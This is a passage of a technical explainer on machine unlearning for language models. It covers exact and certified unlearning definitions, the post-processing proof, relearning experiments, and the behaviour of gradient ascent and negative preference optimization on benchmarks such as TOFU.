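# Why provable unlearning guarantees survive post-processing while heuristic methods fail

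## What does it mean to unlearn data from a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some chosen part of its training data had never been there. The obvious way to do this is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. That works, but for a large model it takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request, so most research in the field looks for ways to get the same result, or a close approximation, with less compute.

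Research on unlearning was originally motivated by privacy. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. The Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Deleting their rows from a table is easy, but thousands of models had already been trained on those rows, and continuing to use those models may be illegal under some readings of European privacy law.

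Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a language model (trains a finished model a little further) on the notes of 5,000 patients so that it can draft letters. One patient then asks the clinic to remove her 30 notes. All the notes together are the training set, her 30 notes are the forget set, and the other patients' notes are the retain set. If the clinic goes back to the original model and fine-tunes it on the retain set alone, it gets the retrained model, which papers also call the oracle, gold or retain model.

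The retrained model may still get some things about her right. Her husband's notes might mention her diabetes, or the model might correctly guess that she takes a common drug. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe the goal as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set, so the model may keep whatever the retain set supplies on its own.

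### Why one retrained model is not enough

Training a model twice on the same data produces two different models. The program draws random starting weights, shuffles the examples and, for some kinds of model, adds new noise at every step. The clinic begins from a finished model, so its starting weights are fixed, but the examples are still shuffled. Even when all of these choices are fixed, the results can differ because arithmetic spread over several processors can vary in the last digits. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator 24 times with identical random draws. The finished weights still lay about 5 to 6 percent of their length apart (33 percent for one run), although the score for image quality hardly changed.

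Language models behave similarly. For a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the loss of 0.0076 when only the starting weights vary, 0.0072 when only the data order varies and 0.0082 when both do. Either source alone produces most of the spread. These differences are small, but the loss is an average and can hide larger differences in individual predictions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuning runs that both reach 60 percent accuracy while only 20 percent of their predictions overlap. Longer training does not always remove these differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that models trained from different seeds drift apart early and that the smaller ones never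 come back together.

The proper target for an unlearned model is the probability distribution over models that retraining could have produced, not a single set of weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses this distribution as its reference for correct forgetting.

Measuring how far an unlearned model's weights are from those of one retrained model can mislead in both directions. Two models retrained without the same record may have very different weights, so a large distance doesn't show that unlearning failed. A small distance doesn't show that it worked, either. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model with one weight per record, where each weight stays at exactly zero unless its record was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks the patient's weight to 0.001, the model is very close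 to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero still knows her record was in the training data.

The same randomness makes it risky to judge an unlearning method from one trained model, which is common practice. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers from 75 seeds in each setting and then made them forget a class of images. With one method, SSD, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across starting models. Rerunning SSD on the same starting model would not have revealed this variation, because SSD is deterministic and gives the same result every time. Another method, which retrains on random labels, showed almost no variation, but you can't tell how much a method varies from a single starting model.

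### Exact and certified unlearning

Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model, the training set and the forget set and returns a new model.

Unlearning is exact if $U(A(D), D, F)$ and $A(R)$ have the same probability distribution for every $D$ and $F$. Ginart and colleagues introduced this definition for random training procedures, on the condition that the forget set is chosen independently of the trained model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the two distributions over models must be equal, and that agreement on a list of test questions is not enough. Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, so the hard part is satisfying it with less computation.

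Certified unlearning relaxes "the same" to "provably close". For two numbers $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, both of these inequalities must hold for every set $T$ of possible models:

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{A}(R) \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\bar{A}(R) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] + \delta$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the certifying algorithm, which never receives the forget set and whose output serves as the reference. For now, we can think of $\bar{A}(R)$ as the retrained model. The probabilities are over the randomness of training and unlearning, with the data held fixed.

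Each set $T$ corresponds to a yes-or-no property of a model. Suppose $T$ contains every model that names the patient's drug correctly when asked, and 2 percent of retrained models do so by luck. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, and at most about 3.4 percent of unlearned models can name the drug. The bound also covers every other property, including ones nobody has thought to test.

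The parameter $\varepsilon$ therefore limits how many times more likely any outcome can become. The factor is 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$, about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$, which rules out very little. The parameter $\delta$ adds a fixed allowance to the probability bound. Guo and colleagues describe it as a limit on the probability that the $\varepsilon$ bound fails. It needs to be small because a procedure that retrains properly 99 times in 100 and otherwise returns the original model satisfies both inequalities with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If both parameters are zero, the distributions must again be equal.

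The bound must hold in both directions because one direction alone doesn't rule out forgetting too much. Suppose the clinic's method makes the model refuse every question about the patient. The model never names her drug, so the inequality with the unlearned model on the left holds for that property. But retrained models would mostly offer some guess, so the refusals suggest that there was something to hide. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, warn that such over-forgetting can reveal that a record was in the training set. If 90 percent of retrained models would guess, the reverse inequality, with the values above, requires at least 54 percent of unlearned models to guess too.

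The form of the inequalities comes from differential privacy, a property of training procedures whose output distribution barely changes when one record is added or removed. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, while certified unlearning limits only the influence of the forget set, and only after a deletion request.

### What to compare with

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, write the definition with an unspecified certifying algorithm because earlier papers had used two different ones. Ginart's and Guo's groups compare with the retrained model itself, so $\bar{A}(R) = A(R)$. Sekhari and colleagues, whose 2021 definition *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) restates, instead retrain without the forget set and then apply the unlearning procedure to the result with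 an empty deletion request:

$$\bar{A}(R) = U(A(R), R, \varnothing)$$

Nobody has to run this computation. It exists only for the proof.

Applying $U$ to the retrained model as well matters when $U$ adds random noise to the weights, as many certified methods do. A noisy unlearned model is easy to tell from a clean retrained one, even if the noise has wiped out every trace of the patient. Adding the same noise to the retrained model removes that irrelevant difference, so any remaining gap comes from the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use this reference. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) also uses it, and explicitly defines "certified" as closeness to a reference distribution, not as passing an audit.

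The drawback is that the reference can be a bad model. For example, a procedure could ignore its input and always return the same untrained network. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, point out that this reveals nothing about the deleted data but fails any definition that requires resemblance to retraining, which they consider a fault in the definition. If the definition allows any certifying algorithm, this useless procedure passes with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, therefore warns that a certified guarantee needs a separate analysis of whether the resulting model is still correct. *Tight Bounds* provides one such check, "deletion capacity", which is the largest number of records a method can remove before its expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by more than a set amount.

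Either reference is good enough for the patient, since neither has access to her notes. The paper's choice of reference matters more to the clinic, because only a comparison with the retrained model itself also lets it learn something about the quality of the model it will be left with.

### What happens to the model next

Few models stay unchanged after unlearning. The clinic may fine-tune its model again on next year's notes, quantize it by rounding the weights to a coarse grid to save memory, or distil it by training a smaller model to imitate its answers. It may also merge the model with another, for instance by averaging their weights. People will query the model too, some with prompts designed to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

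All of these are post-processing, which means anything done to or computed from the model after unlearning. A certified bound carries over to each of them with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, as long as the step does not reintroduce information from the forget set. Fine-tuning on her notes or merging with a saved copy of the original model would reintroduce it.

Heuristic unlearning covers any method that people judge by testing the finished model, without proving a limit on its distance from a reference. These methods therefore have no such bound that could survive post-processing. The best-known examples for language models are gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget-set answers as ones to avoid.

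### A dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about whether such methods should be called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that take a precisely specified forget set and produce a model close to one retrained without it. They call lowering the probability of certain outputs suppression, a category that includes gradient ascent and NPO. Scrambling the model's internal activations on a topic is obfuscation, overwriting a fact is editing, and training a model to say "I don't know" is refusal.

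They object to the evidence offered for unlearning as well as to how the word is used. If a test rewards fewer correct answers about the forget set, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though it behaves nothing like a model retrained without that data. They give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. The model might refuse to solve those exact problems and still be better at mathematics because it trained on them. The retraining standard requires removing that extra skill too, to the extent that the retrained model would lack it.

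There are also good reasons to use the word "unlearning" more broadly. In WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, unlearning means losing a dangerous ability. Nobody can list the documents that ability came from, and Xu and colleagues note that unlearning requests for language models often don't specify a training subset. Exact unlearning of one virology textbook might leave the ability intact, because hundreds of other texts cover the same material. A safety team would consider that a failure even if the model perfectly matched one retrained without the textbook. Similarly, a patient may only want a chatbot never to mention her. Yoon and colleagues agree that such silence is often enough, but they don't want it to be called by the same name as deletion. Marino and colleagues instead require unlearning to change the model's parameters, so removing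 a concept can count but filtering outputs doesn't.

Triantafillou and colleagues call the retraining goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, given some examples of it. In their illustration, the forget set holds a star and two circles. After untraining, the model gets only the star wrong, because it has seen plenty of other circles and still classifies them correctly. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars. Unlearning in this sense is still judged against a retrained model, but the forget set is larger because it includes every example of the behaviour. They concede that it may be impossible in practice to specify that larger set, and that for a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set to remove.

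The two proposals thus give the same word opposite meanings, but they share the more useful principle that a claim of unlearning should name the model it is measured against. "Untraining" is arguably the clearer term for the retraining goal. But researchers working on exact and certified guarantees have used "unlearning" for years, and their work does not fit Yoon and colleagues' definition perfectly either. Read strictly, that definition would rule out Sekhari's reference, because a retrained model with noise added is no longer a retrained model.

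## Why does a certified guarantee survive every later change to the model?

Any yes-or-no property of a fine-tuned, quantized or distilled copy is indirectly a property of the unlearned model it came from, so a certified guarantee already applies to it. The proof takes only a few lines, but its conditions need more care because some things engineers routinely do after unlearning don't meet them.

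### The proof

Write $M$ for the unlearned model $U(A(D), D, F)$ and $\bar{M}$ for the reference $\bar{A}(R)$. In this shorter notation, the definition requires that for every set $T$ of models

$$\Pr[M \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{M} \in T] + \delta,$$

and that the same holds with $M$ and $\bar{M}$ exchanged.

Start with a later step that has no randomness of its own, such as rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Call the step $f$, and let $W$ be any set of things it could produce. Some models land in $W$ after the step and others don't. The ones that do form the preimage of $W$:

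$$f^{-1}(W) = \{m : f(m) \in W\}.$$

The rounded model lies in $W$ exactly when the model before rounding lay in the preimage. For a single weight, "the rounded weight is 0.3" and "the weight was between 0.25 and 0.35" are the same event under two descriptions. And the preimage is a set of models like any other, so the definition applies to it:

$$\Pr[f(M) \in W] = \Pr[M \in f^{-1}(W)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{M} \in f^{-1}(W)] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(\bar{M}) \in W] + \delta.$$

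Exchanging $M$ and $\bar{M}$ gives the other inequality. The argument requires only that $f$ be measurable, which is true of any step a computer can carry out. The change can be large or small, smooth or not, and whoever did the unlearning need not have foreseen it. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) give this argument for unlearning directly in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*. They need it because their method adds noise to the weights and then fine-tunes for one round on the retained data to recover accuracy.

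Fine-tuning usually has randomness of its own, since the program shuffles or samples the examples. Let $\rho$ stand for all the random choices in the later step, and suppose they are independent of the randomness in training and unlearning. Fix them at some value $r$. The step is then deterministic, and the argument above gives

$$\Pr[f(M, r) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(\bar{M}, r) \in W] + \delta.$$

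This holds for every $r$ with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so it also holds on average over $r$, and that average is the probability we wanted. For $\delta = 0$, the lecture notes *Properties of Differential Privacy* (Wu, 2021) prove the result slightly differently, by treating the model and the random bits together as one output, which makes the later step a deterministic function of the pair.

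A sequence of post-processing steps is itself a post-processing step, so the bound doesn't loosen as the sequence grows. Fine-tuning the model 50 times leaves the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as fine-tuning it once. Some random steps tighten the bound, and one family of certified methods relies on this.

The proof depends on the definition covering sets of models, but Koloskova and colleagues write their inequalities for a single observed model. Taken literally, their version would guarantee almost nothing for a method that adds continuous noise, because the probability of producing any exact list of weights is zero, and $0 \le 0 + \delta$ is always true. It also wouldn't survive rounding, which maps infinitely many models to one. This is a slip of notation more than a flaw in their method, because their proofs bound a divergence between the whole distributions. *Sequential Subspace Noise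 Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, which builds on their work, writes the definition with sets.

For exact unlearning, where $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, the proof shows that $f(M)$ and $f(\bar{M})$ have the same distribution. If the clinic unlearns exactly and then fine-tunes, the resulting model has the same distribution as a retrained model after the same fine-tuning.

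Information theorists know the general fact as the data-processing inequality: processing a sample can't make it easier to tell which of two distributions the sample came from. One way to see it is to ask for the smallest $\delta$ that works at a given $\varepsilon$. For the first of the two inequalities, that is

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \sup_T \big(\Pr[M \in T] - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{M} \in T]\big),$$

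where the supremum runs over all sets of models. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, identify this quantity as a standard measure of distance between distributions, the hockey-stick divergence. After a deterministic step, only the preimages still compete for the supremum, and a maximum over fewer sets can't be larger.

Processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, and the converse, which is more surprising, also holds. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) restates Blackwell's 1953 result that if one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every error rate, then some random processing turns the easier pair into the harder one. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) makes survival under post-processing an axiom that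 any definition of differential privacy must satisfy. The same requirement seems right for unlearning, because without it an attacker could get around the protection with a small amount of computation.

### What the bound means for someone testing the model

Suppose an examiner receives one model and has to decide whether it is the clinic's unlearned model or a draw from the reference distribution. She can use any test she likes. Its false-alarm rate is how often it announces "unlearned" for a reference model, and its detection rate is how often it announces "unlearned" for a model that really is. If we take $T$ to be the set of models that set off the alarm, the definition becomes

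$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is $2.71828 \times 0.01 + 0.00001$, or about 2.7 percent, so she misses at least 97 of every 100 unlearned models on average. If she initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, an alarm can raise the probability of "unlearned" to about 73 percent at most.

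A test with more false alarms can detect more. At a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the formula above puts no limit on detection, but the reverse inequality still caps it at about 82 percent. Kairouz and colleagues prove that requiring these two limits on error rates to hold for every test is equivalent to the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats the whole curve of best achievable error rates as the basic object and as the complete description of how hard two distributions are to distinguish.

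Now the clinic fine-tunes the unlearned model on next year's notes, quantizes it, and publishes its answers to a thousand questions. The examiner sees only the answers. If she had a test on them with a 1 percent false-alarm rate and, say, 10 percent detection, anyone holding the unlearned model could run the same fine-tuning, quantization and questions, and then apply her test. That whole routine would be a test of the unlearned model with 10 percent detection, which the guarantee rules out. The 2.7 percent limit on detection therefore applies to the published answers too.

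A weak guarantee survives later changes just as well as a strong one. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the maximum detection rate is 1.1 percent for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 20 percent for $\varepsilon = 3$, and 99.3 percent for $\varepsilon = 5$. The guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5$ still holds after any amount of fine-tuning, but it offers little protection because it allows near-perfect detection.

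Post-processing also can't add a guarantee that was missing at the start. Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee for strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere and have a single minimum. They also test the method on ResNet-18, an image network whose loss is not convex. The closure argument still applies to the network's fine-tuning round, but there is no proven bound to preserve.

### What the later step may use

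The definition holds $D$ and $F$ fixed, so the retain set is a constant, and a later step can use it as freely as it uses a learning rate. Fine-tuning on the other patients' notes therefore does not weaken the guarantee.

Differential privacy is stricter here because it compares two different datasets, so a step that goes back to the data isn't post-processing. Wu's lecture notes show that a step with parameter $\varepsilon_1$ followed by one that uses the data again with parameter $\varepsilon_2$ has a total parameter of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. In unlearning, both sides of the comparison share one retain set, and only the deleted data needs hiding. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) uses the same difference to justify adding less noise than differential privacy would require.

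The shared reference also limits what an examiner can learn about the deleted notes. Suppose she knows everything in the retain set and wants to decide between two versions of the patient's notes, one with a certain diagnosis and one without. The unlearned model is close to the same reference in both cases. Heinzler and colleagues cite the result that the two unlearned distributions are within $(2\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$ of each other, which follows from applying the definition twice. With the numbers above, a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate detects the diagnosis, when it is present, at most about 7.4 percent of the time. This bound is weaker than the 2.7 percent bound, but it also survives post-processing.

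The forget set is a constant too, so the inequality holds even for a step that uses it. The bound therefore covers an attacker who has a copy of the patient's 30 notes and checks the model against them line by line.

It also means that fine-tuning both $M$ and $\bar{M}$ on her notes leaves them as close as before. The earlier rule against reintroducing information from the forget set is still needed, because such fine-tuning trains the reference on her notes too. The reference is then no longer the output of a certifying algorithm, and closeness to it no longer shows that anything has been removed. A step that uses only the retain set and unrelated data avoids this problem, because the transformed reference still does not depend on her notes.

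The later step must not use any other output of the same training run, such as the original model $A(D)$. That model is random, depends on the forget set, and is correlated with $M$, but the certificate limits only the distribution of $M$, not the joint distribution of $(M, A(D))$. A later step that discarded the unlearned model and returned the original would undo the unlearning. Kairouz and colleagues require the later result to be independent of the data given the released output, so that the data can affect it only through that output.

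Some violations are easy to miss:

- An engineer tries several fine-tuning recipes and keeps the one whose answers best match the original model. The original model has now influenced the result, although nobody copied a single weight.
- The clinic's model drafts letters. If the original model drafted some of the letters in next year's notes, fine-tuning on those notes can bring back what it had memorised about the patient.
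- A later program reuses the random seed that generated the unlearning noise. It could regenerate the noise and subtract it, which breaks the assumption that the later random choices are independent.

An old checkpoint is safe only if it has a guarantee of its own. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) proposes a method that relies on such a checkpoint. The method anonymises the training data, or adds differentially private noise to it, and then trains a base model on the protected version. For everyday use, it fine-tunes that model on the original records. When a deletion request arrives, it discards the everyday model, returns to the base model and fine-tunes it on only the retained originals. Any information about the deleted records in the new model has therefore passed through the protected data. The guarantee concerns privacy rather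 than closeness to retraining, but it survives later training for the same reason.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that deletion guarantees can also fail when deletion requests depend on what the provider has published. An earlier release of the original model can cause harm that later unlearning cannot undo.

### What survives is closeness, not ignorance

The inequality compares $f(M)$ with $f(\bar{M})$, both after the same step. It does not compare $f(M)$ with the reference as it was before.

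Suppose 1 percent of reference models can name the patient's drug. With $\varepsilon = 1$, at most about 2.7 percent of unlearned models can name it. The clinic then fine-tunes on new notes in which many patients with her condition take that drug, and 10 percent of the fine-tuned reference models now name it. The guarantee now allows up to about 27 percent of the fine-tuned unlearned models to name it. Her drug has become easier to guess, but fine-tuning would also have made it easier to guess for a model that never saw her notes.

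This affects how to interpret relearning experiments, in which researchers fine-tune an unlearned model and check whether the removed knowledge returns. A rise in accuracy alone doesn't show that unlearning failed. The researchers also have to fine-tune retrained models the same way and compare the results.

### Why matching answers is not enough

The proof works for any random quantity, not just a list of weights $M$. Let $q(m)$ be a measurement of a model $m$, such as its answers to a fixed list of questions. If $q(M)$ and $q(\bar{M})$ are provably close, then for every function $h$, the same bound holds for $h(q(M))$ and $h(q(\bar{M}))$. The guarantee does not cover quantities that depend on other features of the model.

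A match in answers therefore covers anything computed from those answers, such as a score, a summary, a filtered version, or a new model trained from random weights on those answers alone. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, which starts from the weights, because two models can answer every question identically and still have very different weights.

A small invented example shows how much difference this can make. Let the score

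$$y = g \cdot u$$

be the amount by which the model's log-odds of naming the right drug exceed guesswork. Here $u$ is what the model has memorised and $g$ is a gate that lets it through. Guesswork names the drug 2 percent of the time. The original model has $g = 1$ and $u = 8$, and names it about 98 percent of the time.

An unlearning method sets $g = 0$ and leaves $u$ unchanged, while the retrained model has $g = 1$ and $u = 0$. Both have a score of zero, and both name the drug 2 percent of the time. If they also agree on all other questions, no test of their answers can distinguish them. But the first model still stores the whole memory in $u$, and anyone who finds the gate $g$ and sets it back to 1 recovers the original model.

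Ordinary fine-tuning can also open the gate, without anyone looking for it. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes both models on other patients' notes, which never mention her, and this pushes $y$ upward with constant force at a learning rate of 0.01. Each gradient descent step then adds $0.01u$ to $g$ and $0.01g$ to $u$. In the masked model $u$ is 8, so the gate opens by about 0.08 per step. After ten steps $y$ is about 6.4 and the model names the drug 93 percent of the time. In the retrained model the same ten steps raise $y$ to about 0.1, and it names the drug 2.2 percent of the time.

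A certificate on the weights would have ruled out the masked model. Let $T$ be the set of models with $u > 4$. This set contains every masked model and no retrained model, so the definition requires $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta$. That holds only if $\delta = 1$, and a certificate with $\delta = 1$ guarantees nothing.

Provable methods can have the same flaw if the proof covers the wrong quantity. Chourasia and Shah study definitions that let a company keep its model secret and require closeness only for what it publishes, such as predictions. They prove that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some method meets the bound with $\delta = 0$ on each release, but someone who watches enough later releases can still identify the deleted record. The secret model retains the record, and each release reveals a little of it. Post-processing protects anything computed from a single release, but the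 next release is computed from the secret model, not from the previous release. They propose applying the bound to the model itself and forbidding any hidden state that deleted records could have influenced.

Tests of heuristic methods usually measure only a small part of what a model's answers could show, often a single accuracy figure. A property of one finished object can also disappear when the object changes, as Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues point out for an older privacy standard called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as postcode and age, appears in at least k rows. Deleting a few rows can leave a combination in fewer than k rows, so the table is no longer k-anonymous. A probabilistic version instead requires that an intruder have at most a 1/k chance of linking a person to the right row. If randomly shuffling the identifying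 details provides that limit, later processing can't undo it.

An empirical unlearning score also depends on the strength of the attacks used to measure it. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) scores unlearning by how badly attackers do at telling forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. Retraining scores about 1, and a model that gives the attackers a perfect advantage scores 0. An image classifier trained without differential privacy scored 0.587 without any unlearning, which the paper attributes partly to the weakness of current attacks. Classifiers trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon$ between 50 and 600 scored 0.93 or more without any unlearning, although the theoretical bound at such values rules out practically nothing. A better attack could lower all of these scores even if the models stayed the same.

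## What do gradient ascent and preference-based methods change in a model?

Heuristic methods fine-tune the original model on a loss that lowers or scrambles something measurable on the forget set. Most add a second term to keep the model useful. Xu and colleagues write the general form as

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_0).$$

Here $L_f$ is a removal loss on the forget set, $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and $\Omega$ penalises distance from the original weights $\theta_0$. The engineer chooses the coefficients $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$, and can set any of them to zero. The methods differ mainly in $L_f$. The formula does not include the retrained model, because unlearning is only needed when that model is unavailable.

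For a question $x$ in the forget set with answer $y$, let $p$ be the probability the current model gives $y$, and $q$ the probability the original model gave it. Each is the product of one probability per token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. Unlearning changes $p$ but not $q$.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers $-\log p$. Gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimising

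$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F[\log p],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set. With learning rate $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_F[\nabla_\theta \log p].$$

Training on the patient's notes pushed $\log p$ up, and gradient ascent pushes it down in the hope of roughly reversing that training. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) explains why this goes wrong. The loss has no floor, since $\log p$ falls towards minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero. Cutting $p$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ makes no difference that anyone asking the model questions would notice, but it lowers the loss by about 23, as much as cutting $p$ from 1 to $10^{-10}$.

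The gradient doesn't fade either. Suppose the answer is a single token, and let $z$ be the score the model assigns to that token before converting scores into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p.$$

The gradient at the model's outputs scales with $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token in the target answer. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so the updates get smaller as the model learns. In gradient ascent, it grows towards 1 as $p$ approaches zero, so the updates are strongest for answers the model has already stopped giving. These updates also make the model's other text worse, because the same weights produce it.

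The standard test bed is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned language models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 10-author task, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. On the 2-author task, its similarity to a retrained model peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern an engineer could use to decide when to stop.

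Gradient difference adds ordinary training on retain data:

$$L_{GD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_F[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_R[\log p],$$

where in the second average $p$ is the probability of the right answer to a retain-set question. Maini and colleagues draw one retain example for each forget example, so that the cost depends on the size of the forget set and not on the size of the whole training set. The new term pushes back when retained answers get worse, but it doesn't supply a floor. It can't go below zero itself, and a model that keeps its retained answers intact can still lower the total forever by making the forgotten ones less likely. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, gradient ascent with a retain term also peaked and collapsed on the 2-author task. Maini and colleagues found that gradient difference did the most collateral damage close to the target: answers about the other invented authors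 suffered most, answers about real authors less, and general facts hardly at all.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) classes gradient ascent, NPO and NPO's variant SimNPO as methods that use only the forget set, and shows that the outcome of such methods depends on the order of earlier training. Methods that add a retain term fall outside this class.

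### Negative preference optimization

NPO gives the forget loss a floor. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method for training a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A forget set supplies only answers to avoid, so they dropped the preferred answer from the formula. What remains, for one example, is

$$\ell_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

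where $\beta > 0$ is a setting chosen in advance. The expression inside the logarithm is always greater than 1, so the loss can approach zero but never pass it.

To find the gradient, write $r = \log(p/q)$ for the log-ratio. The loss becomes $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta r})$, and its derivative with respect to $r$ is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta r}}{1 + e^{\beta r}} = \frac{2e^{\beta r}}{1 + e^{\beta r}} = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + q^{\beta}}.$$

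Since $q$ is fixed, $\nabla_\theta r = \nabla_\theta \log p$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{NPO} = w\,\nabla_\theta \log p, \qquad w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + q^{\beta}}.$$

This is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight $w$. At the start $p = q$, so $w = 1$ and the two methods take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely than it was originally, $w$ falls towards zero.

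If $\beta$ goes to 0, both $p^{\beta}$ and $q^{\beta}$ go to 1, so $w$ goes to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The loss behaves the same way. For small $\beta$ it equals

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + r + \frac{\beta r^2}{4} + \dots,$$

and apart from a constant, the only term that survives the limit is $r = \log p - \log q$, which is the gradient ascent loss minus another constant.

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, use in their experiments. At a log-ratio of $-10$ the weight is 0.54. At $-50$ it is

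$$w = \frac{2e^{-5}}{1 + e^{-5}} \approx 0.013,$$

so this example now contributes about 1.3 percent of what it would contribute under gradient ascent, and training on it has nearly stopped. With $\beta = 0.01$ the weight at the same point would still be 0.76. In practice the slowdown can be milder than these numbers suggest. Zhang and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes and so partly cancels a general shrinking of the gradients.

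For a 50-token answer, a log-ratio of $-50$ makes the whole answer about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ times as likely as before, but it multiplies each token's probability by only $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, on average. If the original model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, NPO almost stops lowering the probabilities when the typical token is still at about 0.36. Whether that is too little forgetting or too much depends on what the retrained model would do, but the loss measures distance only from the original model.

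NPO keeps changing the model, but more and more slowly. If the magnitude of $\nabla_\theta \log p$ stays constant and $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a log-ratio of $-100$ takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching $-50$. Under gradient ascent, it would take twice as many. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for logistic regression with few, nearly orthogonal forget examples: the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. There is no such proof for language models, but their experimental results are consistent with it. NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that resembled a retrained model after forgetting 20 authors while remaining useful. It typically gave fluent wrong answers where gradient ascent gave gibberish.

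The brake works poorly early on. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured the weights during the first pass over the forget set and found most of them close to 1, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and loses usefulness quickly. They also object to using the original model as the yardstick, because it says little about how far each example still has to go. Their alternative, SimNPO, removes $q$ and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens. With its optional margin set to zero, the loss for one example is

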